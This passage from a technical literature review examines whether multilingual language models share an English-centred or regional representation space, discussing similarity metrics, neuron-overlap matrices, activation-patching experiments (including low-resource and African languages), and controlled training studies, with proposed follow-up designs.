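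The pattern was weaker in Aya Expanse 32B, Cohere's multilingual model, where Said and Shock had only five African languages and one control, Finnish. The African languages were significantly more similar to one another than to Finnish at only two of 11 layers, both near the end of the network (0.646 against 0.554 at layer 32, and 0.625 against 0.458 at layer 36). Comparisons within and across families were not significant at any layer. But the comparison across families has only six African pairs and three pairs with Finnish, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance once in 84 times. Corrected for 11 layers, that gives a p-value of 0.13, so this comparison could not have reached significance. The Afro-Asiatic comparison in Gemma had the same problem. Its lowest possible corrected p-value was 0.055, which it reached at three layers.

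### Why this is not yet a regional hub

Said and Shock use "regional semantic hub" in a narrow sense, for greater similarity among the sampled African languages on the chosen contrast. They say that this does not establish a general semantic space shared by all African languages, and they set out three main limits:

- **Unchecked translation.** No speaker checked the translations. If Gemini makes similar mistakes in several African languages, the mistakes could make those languages look alike. Some English sentences were odd to begin with, because the same templates had to fit cities and foods.
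- **One contrast.** All the directions concern Africa and the West, so the result may depend on the topic.
- **Dependent pairs.** Nine languages form 36 pairs, and each language appears in eight of them. One unusual language can therefore shift many pairs at once, and the p-values overstate the evidence.

The choice of topic may matter most. Writers in Yoruba or Somali usually treat African places as familiar and Western ones as foreign, while writers in Danish do the reverse. The Africa–West direction could therefore include a contrast between familiar and foreign that points in opposite directions in the African languages and Danish. That alone would make the African languages more similar to one another than to Danish, even if the model represented everything else alike in all of them. Each sentence in the existing data is also labelled by entity type, so the researchers could check this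 by computing a direction from food to cities in every language and comparing those directions instead. If the African languages still grouped together, the topic would be a much less likely explanation.

Even then, a group of similar languages is a hub only if it has a centre and affects what the model does. The published averages do not show whether Swahili, or any other language, is closer to the rest than they are to one another. In a separate steering experiment by Said and Shock, directions for four African countries made English text mention those countries much more often than random directions did. The country directions came from other English sentences, so the experiment did not test the regional pattern.

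### Swahili in reasoning models

In the mathematics study by Liu and colleagues, Swahili was only weakly aligned with English and relatively closer to the other languages, another sign that English may not be every language's nearest neighbour. The researchers cut off each written solution at every tenth of its length and took the hidden state of the last token. They compared that state with the one at the same point in the English solution and with the average for the nine other languages.

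They nonetheless conclude that reasoning converges on an English-centred pathway, especially in well-resourced languages. Part of the evidence is that the correct answer rises through the logit lens's rankings in much the same way in every language. But the answers are numbers, which look the same in every language, so this pattern shows a common sequence of steps but not which language, if any, is at the centre.

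The Swahili result also has weaknesses. An average over nine languages does not show which of them is close, and the similarities are raw cosines, which can be too high when hidden states are crowded together. The solutions are not translations of one another, so 40% of the way through, the Swahili solution may have reached a different step from the English one. But the result appears in all three model sizes, even though the largest model solves far more Swahili problems than the smallest, so poor knowledge of Swahili is less likely to be the whole explanation.

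### Neurons shared between language families

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, published a complete matrix for 15 languages from seven families. They gave Llama-3-8B 2,000 parallel sentences in each language and found the neurons that were active most often. For each pair of languages, they then compared how often the shared neurons were active. Averaging their figures for each of the six Indo-European languages gives:

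| Candidate centre | Average with all 14 others | Average with the nine non-Indo-European languages |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Spanish | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| German | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| English | 0.36 | 0.28 |

English ranks last in both columns, and none of the other 14 languages has English as its nearest neighbour. The first column favours the four Romance languages because they are close to one another, but the second removes that advantage. Researchers who looked only at the English row would have found values of about 0.5 for Chinese, French and Spanish and might have concluded that English was a hub.

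The matrix does not refute the English-hub hypothesis, because frequently active neurons may reflect a language's grammar or spelling more than its meaning. English also worked well as a bridge when the prompt named it as one, raising accuracy in Arabic-to-Hebrew word translation by 17.5 points, from 47.0% to 64.5%. But Hungarian and Chinese helped nearly as much, with gains of 15.3 and 14.9 points.

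Overlap partly followed ancestry. Arabic scored 0.470 with Hebrew, a related language, and 0.161 with Swahili, an unrelated one. But Arabic scored slightly higher with French (0.479) than with Hebrew, and Swahili scored 0.371 with Tagalog but only 0.029 with English, though it is related to neither. Xu and colleagues conclude that overlap matches ancestry within language families but not consistently across them, and suggest that the training data may be responsible. The comparison across families is hard to interpret because their measure of ancestry gives Arabic and Indonesian a similarity of 0.71, although the two languages have no known common ancestor.

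Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, compared all pairs of 31 languages in four model families. They correlated each neuron's activity across parallel sentences, which removes each language's mean, as in step 3. Correlations were higher within language families and within regions, and lower when a pair included a low-resource language. But most of the well-resourced languages in the study are Indo-European, so family, region and resource level overlap.

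### Region, lack of data or kinship

These groupings could arise because the languages are related, because they share a region and its topics, or because the model was trained on little data in each of them.

In Gemma's middle layers, shared region or topic best explains the similarities between languages. At layer 19, pairs from different African families are as similar as pairs within Niger–Congo, so belonging to the same family doesn't increase similarity. At the last layer, Niger–Congo languages are very similar to one another (0.911) but no closer to Afro-Asiatic languages (0.779) than to the controls (0.799). Language family may therefore matter more as the model prepares its output, when related words and spellings become relevant.

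Scarce data explains the Gemma results less well, because Quechua is also low-resource but does not join the African group. A single language is weak evidence, but the angles with English also fit this explanation poorly. Swahili has far more text than Wolof, yet its Africa–West direction is further from the English one (75° against 50°). Lack of data remains a plausible reason for the overlap between Swahili and Tagalog in Llama-3, since they are unrelated and come from different continents. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar mixture in Llama-3.1, where Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese formed one group despite belonging to four families.

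Meyer and Buys give a reason to check such groups after subtracting the means. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, the strong link they found between scarce text and crowded hidden states almost vanishes (a correlation of 0.06) when they measure spread with IsoScore, which ignores the mean. Much of what low-resource languages share there may therefore be a large constant component.

Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) provide the best evidence that related languages sit close together, in *Similarity All The Way Up*. They measured distances between 38 Indo-European languages in 12 models, mostly older ones such as XLM-R, and built trees by joining the closest languages first. The trees largely matched one linguists had derived from vocabulary. Hindi and Urdu were grouped together despite their different scripts, but the Slavic languages split into Cyrillic and Latin-script groups. Because all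 38 languages are related, and close relatives are often spoken near each other, the study cannot separate the effect of kinship from that of region.

A language spoken far from its relatives could separate them. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, belongs to the Austronesian family, like Indonesian and Tagalog. The three explanations predict different neighbours for it:

| Explanation | Languages that should be closest to Malagasy |
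|---|---|
| Shared region | Swahili, Shona |
| Lack of data | Quechua, Guarani |
| Kinship | Javanese, Minangkabau |

Malagasy has borrowed words from Swahili and its relatives, which slightly favours the regional explanation. Maltese, an Afro-Asiatic language in Europe, and Afrikaans, a Germanic language in southern Africa, would allow the same test. Researchers should run the test once with sentences about Africa and once with sentences that have no connection to any region. If Malagasy moved towards Swahili only for the sentences about Africa, the topic would explain the grouping better than a regional space would.

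## Changing hidden states to see whether the shared space is used

Two sentences can have similar hidden states even if the model doesn't use what they share. Suppose the state for a Malagasy sentence is h = s + r, where s is the part it shares with the English translation and r is the rest, and the later layers compute the answer as Wh. If Ws = 0, the answer depends only on r. The sentence would still score well on measures of alignment, and its nearest neighbours would still look like evidence of a hub. To find out whether the model uses s, a researcher has to change s and see whether the answer changes.

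Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Separating Tongue from Thought* that similarity scores, probes and the logit lens cannot show cause and effect. They instead use activation patching, which directly tests whether a model uses the shared space. Few researchers have yet applied this method to low-resource languages.

### How activation patching works

Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model, the donor, into another, the recipient. For layer ℓ, and for corresponding tokens i and i′ in the two prompts,

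h_i(recipient, ℓ) ← h_i′(donor, ℓ)

The model then computes the remaining layers from the altered state. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two prompts with different answers in different languages, so that the output shows what came from which run. The recipient might translate "lemon" from French into Chinese, and the donor "book" from German into Italian.
2. Run the donor prompt and save the state of the chosen token after every layer.
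3. Run the recipient prompt, replace the state of the corresponding token after one layer, and let the model finish.
4. Record whether the output has the donor's meaning or the recipient's, and in whose language.
5. Repeat for each layer and for many pairs of prompts.
6. Repeat everything with control donors.

Patching the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, shows what the model has already computed about that answer by the patched layer. Patching the last token of the word to be translated changes the meaning the model translates. In that case researchers usually overwrite the state in all later layers too, because the tokens that follow can attend to the word at several layers.

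A patch can also change the output for reasons unrelated to meaning, so each control donor leaves something out:

| Donor state | What it brings into the recipient run |
|---|---|
| Matched: the same sentence in another language | Content, output language and task |
| Shuffled: a different sentence | Output language and task, with the wrong content |
| Averaged: the mean of all donor runs | Output language and task, with no particular content |
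| Averaged difference: the donor mean minus the recipient mean, added to the recipient's state | Whatever separates the two sets of runs on average, as a single direction |

If only the matched donor helps, the patch transferred content, whereas an equal effect from the shuffled donor means the effect did not depend on content. Averaging vectors partly cancels their differences and makes the result shorter, so researchers scale the average back up to the usual length. Otherwise, a weak effect might be due only to the vector's short length.

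Zhou and colleagues show why such checks are necessary. They patched states between their single-language models, using 30 facts about capital cities in six languages. One method of mapping states between models changed the probability of the donor's capital, but it did so through a uniform shift rather than by transferring the fact, so they left that method out of their main comparison.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) score complete words in *When Meanings Meet* to avoid counting words that only begin alike. This requires allowing longer outputs in languages whose words take many tokens. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), patching from English to Bengali had a low success rate in all three models, and a ten-token limit cut off many of the answers.

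### Changing the meaning without changing the language

Dumas and colleagues ran the "lemon" and "book" experiment on Llama-2-7B with 200 pairs of prompts. When they patched the last token of the prompt, the most probable output depended on the layer:

| Layers patched | Output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without a patch |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

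The model therefore settles the output language before the meaning of the word reaches the last token.

In a second experiment, they averaged the hidden states for "book" from five translation prompts and patched in the result. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The model wrote "book" in Chinese, with a higher probability than when the state came from a single prompt. If each language had its own representation of a book, the average should have been incoherent. Averaging five prompts from the same language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. Five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B, gave the same result.

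This is good evidence that the models use a shared space for these languages, but it doesn't show whether that space is centred on English. None of these prompts translated from or into English, and averaging would work equally well in a neutral space or one that leans towards English. A shared space may not need English at all, since *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports the same structure in models trained without it. Finnish, Korean and Chinese are typologically distant from English, but all the languages in the experiment have plenty of written text. Estonian appears only in a further test, in which models wrote definitions of the averaged concepts.

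Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They traced how the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a particular concept. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal strength to take effect, and this threshold was similar in all three languages. The researchers concluded that the features are multilingual but that English is the default output, because they act more directly on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

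### Twenty-two translation contrasts

*Language Defaults Before Content*, by Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer, extends patching to Kashmiri, Khmer and Nynorsk. They use sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. The successful run is the donor and the failed run is the recipient. They test 22 such contrasts among ten languages. In seven, the output of both runs is in the same language, so a patch can improve only the content, while in the other 15 it can also change the output language.

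Qian and Scherrer replace the hidden state of only one token, the colon after the name of the output language. They do this after a single layer, and only while the model generates its first token. Their main model is Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

In six contrasts the donor was writing English and the recipient another language. Patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. The table shows how much closer the output then came to the English reference translation, measured in points of chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words:

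| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Averaged | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Averaged difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

After patching, between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the contrast. Patching in a hidden state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as using one from the matching sentence, so at this depth the patch sets the output language without transferring the sentence's content.

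The effect of content appears one layer later. In the seven contrasts that keep the language fixed, the matched donor led the shuffled one by 0.43 points at layer 16 and by 4.43 at layer 17. The jump was much sharper in reading comprehension. On 943 Belebele questions that the model had answered correctly in one language but not in another, accuracy with the matched donor rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. Accuracy with shuffled and averaged donors stayed close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

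The jump is weaker evidence of shared content than it looks, because the model answers these questions with a letter from A to D, which is the same in every language. By layer 17 the donor state may contain little more than the answer letter, which can transfer to another run without any shared representation of the passage. Translation has no such shortcut, so the smaller effect there is better evidence. But four of the seven translation contrasts have English as the output language, and only one has a low-resource language, Nynorsk. Belebele includes neither Nynorsk nor Kashmiri, so the reading test used Bokmål (the other Norwegian standard) and Nepali instead.

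Most donors writing in a language other than English changed the output language only at layers 22 to 24, and did so less often than those writing in English. They turned 44% of Khmer outputs into Chinese and 42% into Hindi, but only 12% of Nynorsk outputs into Swedish and 8% of Ukrainian outputs into Russian.

The order of the three stages was the same in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
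|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled, at the switch to English | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled, when content arrives | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

The stages are less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over several layers and the matched donor already has a small but significant advantage at layer 13.

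Kashmiri is the exception. When the recipient was writing Kashmiri, all four donors changed the language at the same layer, 17, and the experiment could not separate language from content. Qian and Scherrer suggest that the model's tendency to write Kashmiri is so weak that almost anything overrides it. Its translations into Kashmiri averaged 0.13 on xCOMET, a quality scale from 0 to 1, and a language classifier labelled 92% of its unpatched English-to-Kashmiri translations as Hindi. The model therefore fails the competence check, so the result is undecided and does not count against the three stages.

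The experiment changes hidden states only in runs selected because the translation failed. It therefore shows which states can repair a bad translation from Khmer, but not how the model processes the Khmer sentences it translates well.

Qian and Scherrer also found that a signal researchers can identify in a model does not always affect its output. Using sparse autoencoders on Gemma, they captured 91% to 95% of the direction separating Nynorsk from Swedish, or Ukrainian from Russian, with 50 features. Yet changing the features they had identified for these languages did not switch the output from one to the other. The signal behind the switch to English did affect the output, but a search for an "English feature" would have missed it. Changing complete hidden states put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, while changing a handful of hand-checked features left the share between 0% and 5%.

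### Whether English is the default

Qian and Scherrer call the first stage a default English signal, but in the six contrasts behind it, every donor run was producing English and the patched token was the colon in "English:". The patched state therefore carried an instruction to write English, and copying it would make a model write English whether or not English was its default. The Italian donor in the Llama-2 experiment similarly switched the output to Italian from layer 12, which is not evidence that Italian is the model's default.

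Timing is better evidence for a default, since donors with Chinese, Hindi or Russian output took effect several layers later than those with English output. But these languages also differ from English in script. Qian and Scherrer describe the early group as well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet, and that group appears to include the one contrast with a German donor. The narrow patch could also matter, because later layers still have access to the word "Khmer" in the recipient's prompt. They may therefore reverse an early shift towards Chinese if the model takes longer to settle on Chinese than on English.

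Their logit-lens results for Nynorsk do not depend on English-writing donors, but the source sentences there were in English.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) removed information instead of adding it. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in translation between English and ten other languages. In Gemma 3 12B, they switched off the 1% of heads that contributed most to the choice of output language. The model could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English, but it still wrote English when translating into English. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to a strong English default.

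Part of their result fits that explanation poorly. When translating out of English, the model switched between several languages within a sentence. If English were simply what remains when the model loses track of the target language, these translations should have turned into English. The instruction, "Translate from source to target", was also written in English, which could have helped to keep the output in English.

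A cleaner test would average the last-token states from runs with outputs in many languages other than English, so that the average favours none of them. The researcher would insert this average into a recipient run whose prompt contains no English. If the output switched to English, even though none of the averaged runs produced English, the model would have an English default. If the output mixed languages or stayed in the recipient run's language, the present results would show only that the model determines the output language before the content.

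### Word order in Turkish and Japanese

A model could also depend on English for vocabulary but not for grammar. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests this by patching between prompts whose output languages have different word orders. French puts the adjective after the noun, as in "voiture verte" (green car), while Dutch puts it first, as in "rode stoel" (red chair). With a French recipient and a Dutch donor, patching Llama 3 8B at later and later layers changes word order first, then language, then meaning. The model first predicts "voiture". A patch at layer 14 changes this to "verte", which is still French and describes the green car, but follows Dutch word order. From layer 17 the output is "groene", the Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 it is "rode".

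The languages most unlike English here are Turkish and Japanese, which put the verb last. They appear in a set of 154 simple sentences, together with English, Russian and Chinese. The table gives the largest rise in probability that patching produced for each kind of word, with the layer in brackets:

| Model | Donor's word order only | Donor's order and language | Donor's order, language and meaning |
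|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.07 (15) | 0.27 (16) | 0.41 (29) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 (14) | 0.11 (14) | 0.31 (27) |
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.00 (7) | 0.04 (12) | 0.09 (19) |

A separate stage for word order is hard to see in these sentences. In Llama, order and language change at the same layer, and in mGPT the effect of order alone rounds to zero. The paper counts mGPT among the eight of nine model-dataset combinations that support its three-stage sequence, which makes the support look stronger than it is. Meaning does come last in all three models, which agrees with Dumas and colleagues.

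Patching was also less effective from verb-final languages than into them. When the donor run was in Turkish or Japanese, the probability of the donor's word rose by 0.28 in Aya and 0.19 in Llama. When the recipient run was in Turkish or Japanese, it rose by 0.53 and 0.43. States from verb-final runs may be harder for other runs to use, or the models may equally assign lower probabilities to correct Turkish and Japanese words in general. Dividing each rise by the probability the donor run gave its word without patching would help to distinguish the two explanations.

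When Llama 3 and Aya translate "red apple" from German into French, the logit lens shows the English word "apple" in the middle layers, because the noun comes first in French. When they translate from French into German, it shows "red". The English words follow the word order of the target language, and the paper concludes that English is a "conceptual anchor" and not a syntactic one. This is evidence against the idea that the model composes an English sentence and then rearranges it, though the lens shows only the next word and would miss a plan held elsewhere. The lens showed no English words in mGPT, whose training data is balanced across languages.

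This means that a verb-final grammar does not necessarily prevent a model from processing a language in an English-leaning space. We can infer little from this about the effect of scarce data, since Turkish and Japanese both have ample text.

### Interventions in African languages

Lasnier and colleagues included two African languages, Swahili and Wolof. Besides the heads for output language, they found a mostly separate set that keeps the translation faithful to the source. These heads' average output from one translation direction could generally be used in another with little loss of quality. The exception was Wolof, whose directions were less similar to the others by about 0.3 in cosine similarity. The researchers attribute this to the model's poor Wolof, which makes it another case for the competence check. Swahili did not stand out. All 20 directions were to or from English, so the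 experiment could not reveal a centre other than English.

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, found that a direction derived only from English prompts can restore refusals of harmful requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. This suggests that the later layers respond to some of the same signals in these languages as in English. However, many of the apparent refusals in smaller models only expressed uncertainty about the language. The same direction reduced refusals in Arabic, and Faruna did not test directions derived from other languages. The result therefore supports a partly shared space but not an English centre.

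Other causal studies leave out low-resource languages. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) switched off attention heads in two models with more than 70 billion parameters and found that some heads help to answer multi-step questions in all five languages tested, while others matter in only one. It chose the languages for their variety in word order, family and script, but excluded low-resource languages with very different word formation from its scope. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes a similar limit on its finding that models represent a language's identity roughly separately from other information.

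### Comparing three donors in the same low-resource run

None of these experiments compares English with other candidate centres on equal terms. Körner and colleagues come closest. They patched nouns in EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, using two kinds of donor: a prompt that copied an English word, and an average over translations between languages other than English. When the recipient translated from French into English, this average covered 42 language pairs. The recipients translated from languages including Estonian and Finnish, each about 1% of the training data, and Swahili, which the developers did not include in that data.

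When the output was Chinese or Russian, the average without English generally worked as well as the English donor or better. This counts against an English-centred space, but the comparison is uneven because an average over dozens of language pairs contains less noise than a single English prompt, and copying is a different task from translating. Some of the gains over unpatched translation also came from a change in word sense rather than better translation. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and patching moved the output from "avocado" to the expected "attorney" because the other languages do not share the ambiguity.

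The design also provides little evidence about low-resource languages. A patch over the input word replaces the model's representation of that word, so it tests only whether the model can express the inserted meaning in the output language, which was always English, Russian or Chinese. Success with a Swahili prompt therefore does not show that the model represented the meaning of the Swahili word.

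The missing experiment would make the low-resource language the output and vary only the donor. Turkmen is a suitable case, because it has a well-resourced relative in Turkish. The recipient would translate words from Chinese into Turkmen. Three donors would translate a different word into Korean, from English, from Turkish and from Indonesian, which is related to neither Turkmen nor English. With Korean as the output of every donor run, no donor state carries an instruction to write English, which removes the problem with the English default. The researcher would patch the input word from the middle layers onwards and compute, for each donor language d,

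U(d) = P(donor's word in Turkmen, matched state) − P(same word, state for another word)

Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| English hub | English donors work best |
| Hub in a related language | Turkish donors work best |
| Neutral space | All three work about equally well |
| Separate region for Turkmen | All three work poorly, but Turkmen donors work |

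English might still win merely because the model reads it best and so produces cleaner states, the same doubt that hangs over the English steering vectors in Schut and colleagues' study. Keeping only words that the model translates correctly from all three languages would reduce the problem. A second recipient, writing a well-resourced language such as Finnish, would show how large an advantage English has in general:

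A = [U(Turkish) − U(English)] in Turkmen − [U(Turkish) − U(English)] in Finnish

As an invented example, suppose U is 0.55 for Turkish and 0.60 for English in the Turkmen run, and 0.50 and 0.70 in the Finnish run. English has the higher U in both runs, but A is −0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.15, so Turkish states are more useful for writing Turkmen than we would expect from their general quality. A hub that served all languages equally would give a value near zero.

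Turkish and Turkmen share many words, so the list must exclude those with similar spellings. The list also needs to be long, because with 200 words per donor and success rates around one half, a difference of less than about ten percentage points between two donors could easily be chance. The results for Turkmen may be specific to Turkic languages, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with pairs from other families, such as Zulu and Swati or Indonesian and Minangkabau, replacing the unrelated donor where necessary.

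Testing how the model reads Turkmen requires the opposite arrangement, with a Turkmen word as the donor and a run in another language as the recipient. If the model then outputs the Turkmen word's meaning in the recipient run's output language, it has extracted that meaning in a form it can use across languages. In both arrangements the model must first pass the competence check, which probably rules out models as small as EuroLLM-1.7B.

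## Training models to separate the causes

Finished models can show that the hub is weaker in some languages, but they can't show whether scarce text or linguistic distance is responsible. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between a language's share of the training data and its typological distance in English-dominant models. A regression that includes both factors must then estimate each one from the little that the other leaves unexplained. The variance of each estimate grows by a factor of about

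1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.89²) ≈ 4.8

so a study needs nearly five times as many languages to reach the same precision. The language grid proposed earlier lowers the correlation by picking exceptions, but it is limited to the languages and amounts of text that exist. A researcher who trains a model decides how much of each language it sees, and can repeat the run with one thing changed.

### Four ways to vary the training

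One design keeps the language fixed and changes its share of the data. The strictest version uses a copy of English instead of a second language. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) gave every English token a duplicate, so their models learned two languages with the same grammar and meanings but no shared tokens. The models had 85 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. When the copies had equal shares, the input vectors of matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02. With a 90/10 split, the average was 0.28, and hidden states were also more similar. The model trained on the 90/10 split predicted the rarer copy as well as a model trained only on that copy, with twice as much of its text.

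A dominant language can therefore bring another language closer to it when the two differ only in their tokens. But Schäfer and colleagues found no such increase in similarity with English and French. The rarer language still benefited from the common one, but less, and the benefit disappeared with longer training.

Changing a language's share of the training data usually changes its amount of text as well. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, using models trained on 30 languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, predictions in the other languages got worse once English took up more than about 40%. When they fixed the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, English could make up 60% of the data without making those predictions worse. Predictions got worse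 in the first case because the other languages had less text, not because English had a larger share.

The same group also trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages and on languages in Cyrillic script, including Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Mongolian, with English, Russian or both as the main language. English and Russian worked about equally well up to a share of 50%. From 60%, Russian was slightly better, and using both was best at every share. Russian could therefore replace English as a source of help, but Foroutan and colleagues measured only prediction error and benchmark scores, which do not show which language the middle layers were closest to.

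A third option is to fix each language's share of the training data and vary the language or the tokenizer. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) varied both across 39 models, each with a billion parameters and 16 layers. They trained their bilingual models on equal amounts of English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They built the tokenizers, each with 64,000 tokens, from text in 419, 20, five or two languages to vary how many tokens the studied languages had of their own.

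Better tokenizers raised the MEXA score mainly in layers 0 to 8. For English and German, the score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. This supports the earlier suspicion that a language enters the shared space later when the tokenizer fragments its text.

Yet the tokenizer made almost no difference to how much English text helped the model predict the other language. With every tokenizer, English text improved prediction of French, had little effect on German, and worsened prediction of Arabic and Chinese. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that the barrier between scripts does not come from the tokenizer. They tested only two languages on each side, so they can't say whether script, grammar or something else causes the barrier.

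### A model with no English

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests directly whether a shared space needs English. Its main models are small GPT-2-style networks with 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters, trained on about 3.55 billion tokens. Four were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the data and the other languages sharing the rest equally. A fifth was trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, at 25% each.

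A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of each layer's feed-forward block from a small number of active features. A feature found at one layer can contribute to the reconstruction of every later layer. For each feature *f*, the researchers counted how its activations divide among the languages and computed the normalised entropy,

H(f) = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

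where p_l is the proportion in language *l*. A feature that responds only to French scores 0, one that responds equally to two of the five languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In all four mixtures with English, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the output. The model without English followed the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle space can therefore form without English.

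The paper goes too far in calling this space "a fundamental architectural property". Its four-layer models showed no such rise and fall, and the copies of English in the study by Schäfer and colleagues stayed apart when they had equal shares, although the architecture was much the same. Real languages share numbers, names and punctuation, which may help bring them together. Entropy measures only how many languages use a feature, so it cannot show whether French, say, had become the centre of the model without English.

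An appendix contains figures that appear to address the centre, but they are not evidence about it until someone explains how they arose. The appendix reports that features specific to other languages overlap with English ones by 77% when English is 20% of the data and by 84% when it is 90%, while the other languages overlap with one another by 89% in the balanced mixture. If correct, this would mean that English moves towards the centre as its share grows. But the paper counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if those sequences were split exactly in half between them, so overlaps of 77% to 89% are practically impossible under this definition.

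Scarce training data may also keep a language from using features that other languages share. When English made up 90% of the training data, Arabic had about 89 million tokens. The model completed "the opposite of 'men' is" in most other languages using a group of features for men and women, but these were missing in Arabic. They appeared in Arabic in the model trained with 50% English and about 440 million Arabic tokens. Adding them to the model with less Arabic produced the right answer. However, this evidence comes from a single prompt, and the share of English fell as the amount of Arabic rose, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

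### Adding translated text

A shared space might form because training data contains sentences next to their translations. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of each model's data. All four models received the same proportion of text from the translation collections, so a difference in subject matter could not explain the results.

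The average cosine similarity of translations rose sharply between layers 4 and 6 and stayed high until layer 22, but so did that of unrelated sentences, because the hidden states crowded together. Translations were more similar than unrelated sentences even in an untrained model, perhaps because a sentence and its translation share names. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control for any similarity score.

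The researchers also used projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which looks for directions in the two sets of hidden states that vary together and ignores any linear transformation between them. The PWCCA score peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, far above the scores for the untrained model and for shuffled pairs. The proportion of translated text made no visible difference to this score. However, translated text reduced the number of neurons that responded mainly to one language, from 4,666 to about 4,500 for Finnish, and may have sped up sharing during the first 20,000 of 95,000 training steps.

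This weakens one objection to tests on finished models, that alignment merely reflects translations in the training data. It does not remove the objection, since Leino and Tiedemann note that ordinary web text may contain translations that their filters missed. The Finnish data had 40 billion tokens, about half of them repeated, so the study shows that a typologically distant language can share a space with English when text is plentiful. It does not test languages with little text, and with only two languages in the model, it cannot test whether a third is at the centre.

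### Models that never trained together

The single-language models compared by Zhou and colleagues go a step further, because they share no parameters, vocabulary or training text. Besides the nine languages in their main comparison, they paired the English model with models of four languages usually classed as low-resource. The table gives the similarity (CKA) of the middle layers:

| Language | Translations | Shuffled sentences | Gap |
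|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Northern Uzbek | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In the last layer, the gaps ranged from 0.39 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. Amharic had the smallest gap because its shuffled sentences scored high. Its translations were about as similar to English as those of the other three languages.

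"Low-resource" is misleading here, because each of these models trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text, as much as the English model after adjusting for how much content a megabyte holds in each language. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about the effect of typological distance but almost none about the effect of scarce data.

The corpora may also have contained some English. A language classifier labelled 1.54% of the lines in the Swahili corpus as English, 0.76% in Tagalog, 0.58% in Amharic and 0.18% in Uzbek. For Swahili that is roughly 15 megabytes, three times the size of the smallest corpus the researchers trained a model on. But Uzbek, with only about 2 megabytes of English, aligned almost as well as Swahili, so stray English is unlikely to be the main reason for the alignment.

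For the nine main languages, a rotation alone brought one model's hidden states close to another's. After rotation, 88.7% of sentences had their translation as the closest match, compared with 0.2% before. When the researchers patched rotated English states into models of five other languages, using the earlier capital-city facts, the probability of the new country's capital rose in 66% to 85% of cases. Chance would give 50%, and states from the same model gave 76% to 98%. The measure counts any rise, however small, so the answer itself may have changed less often. These experiments did not include the four low-resource languages.

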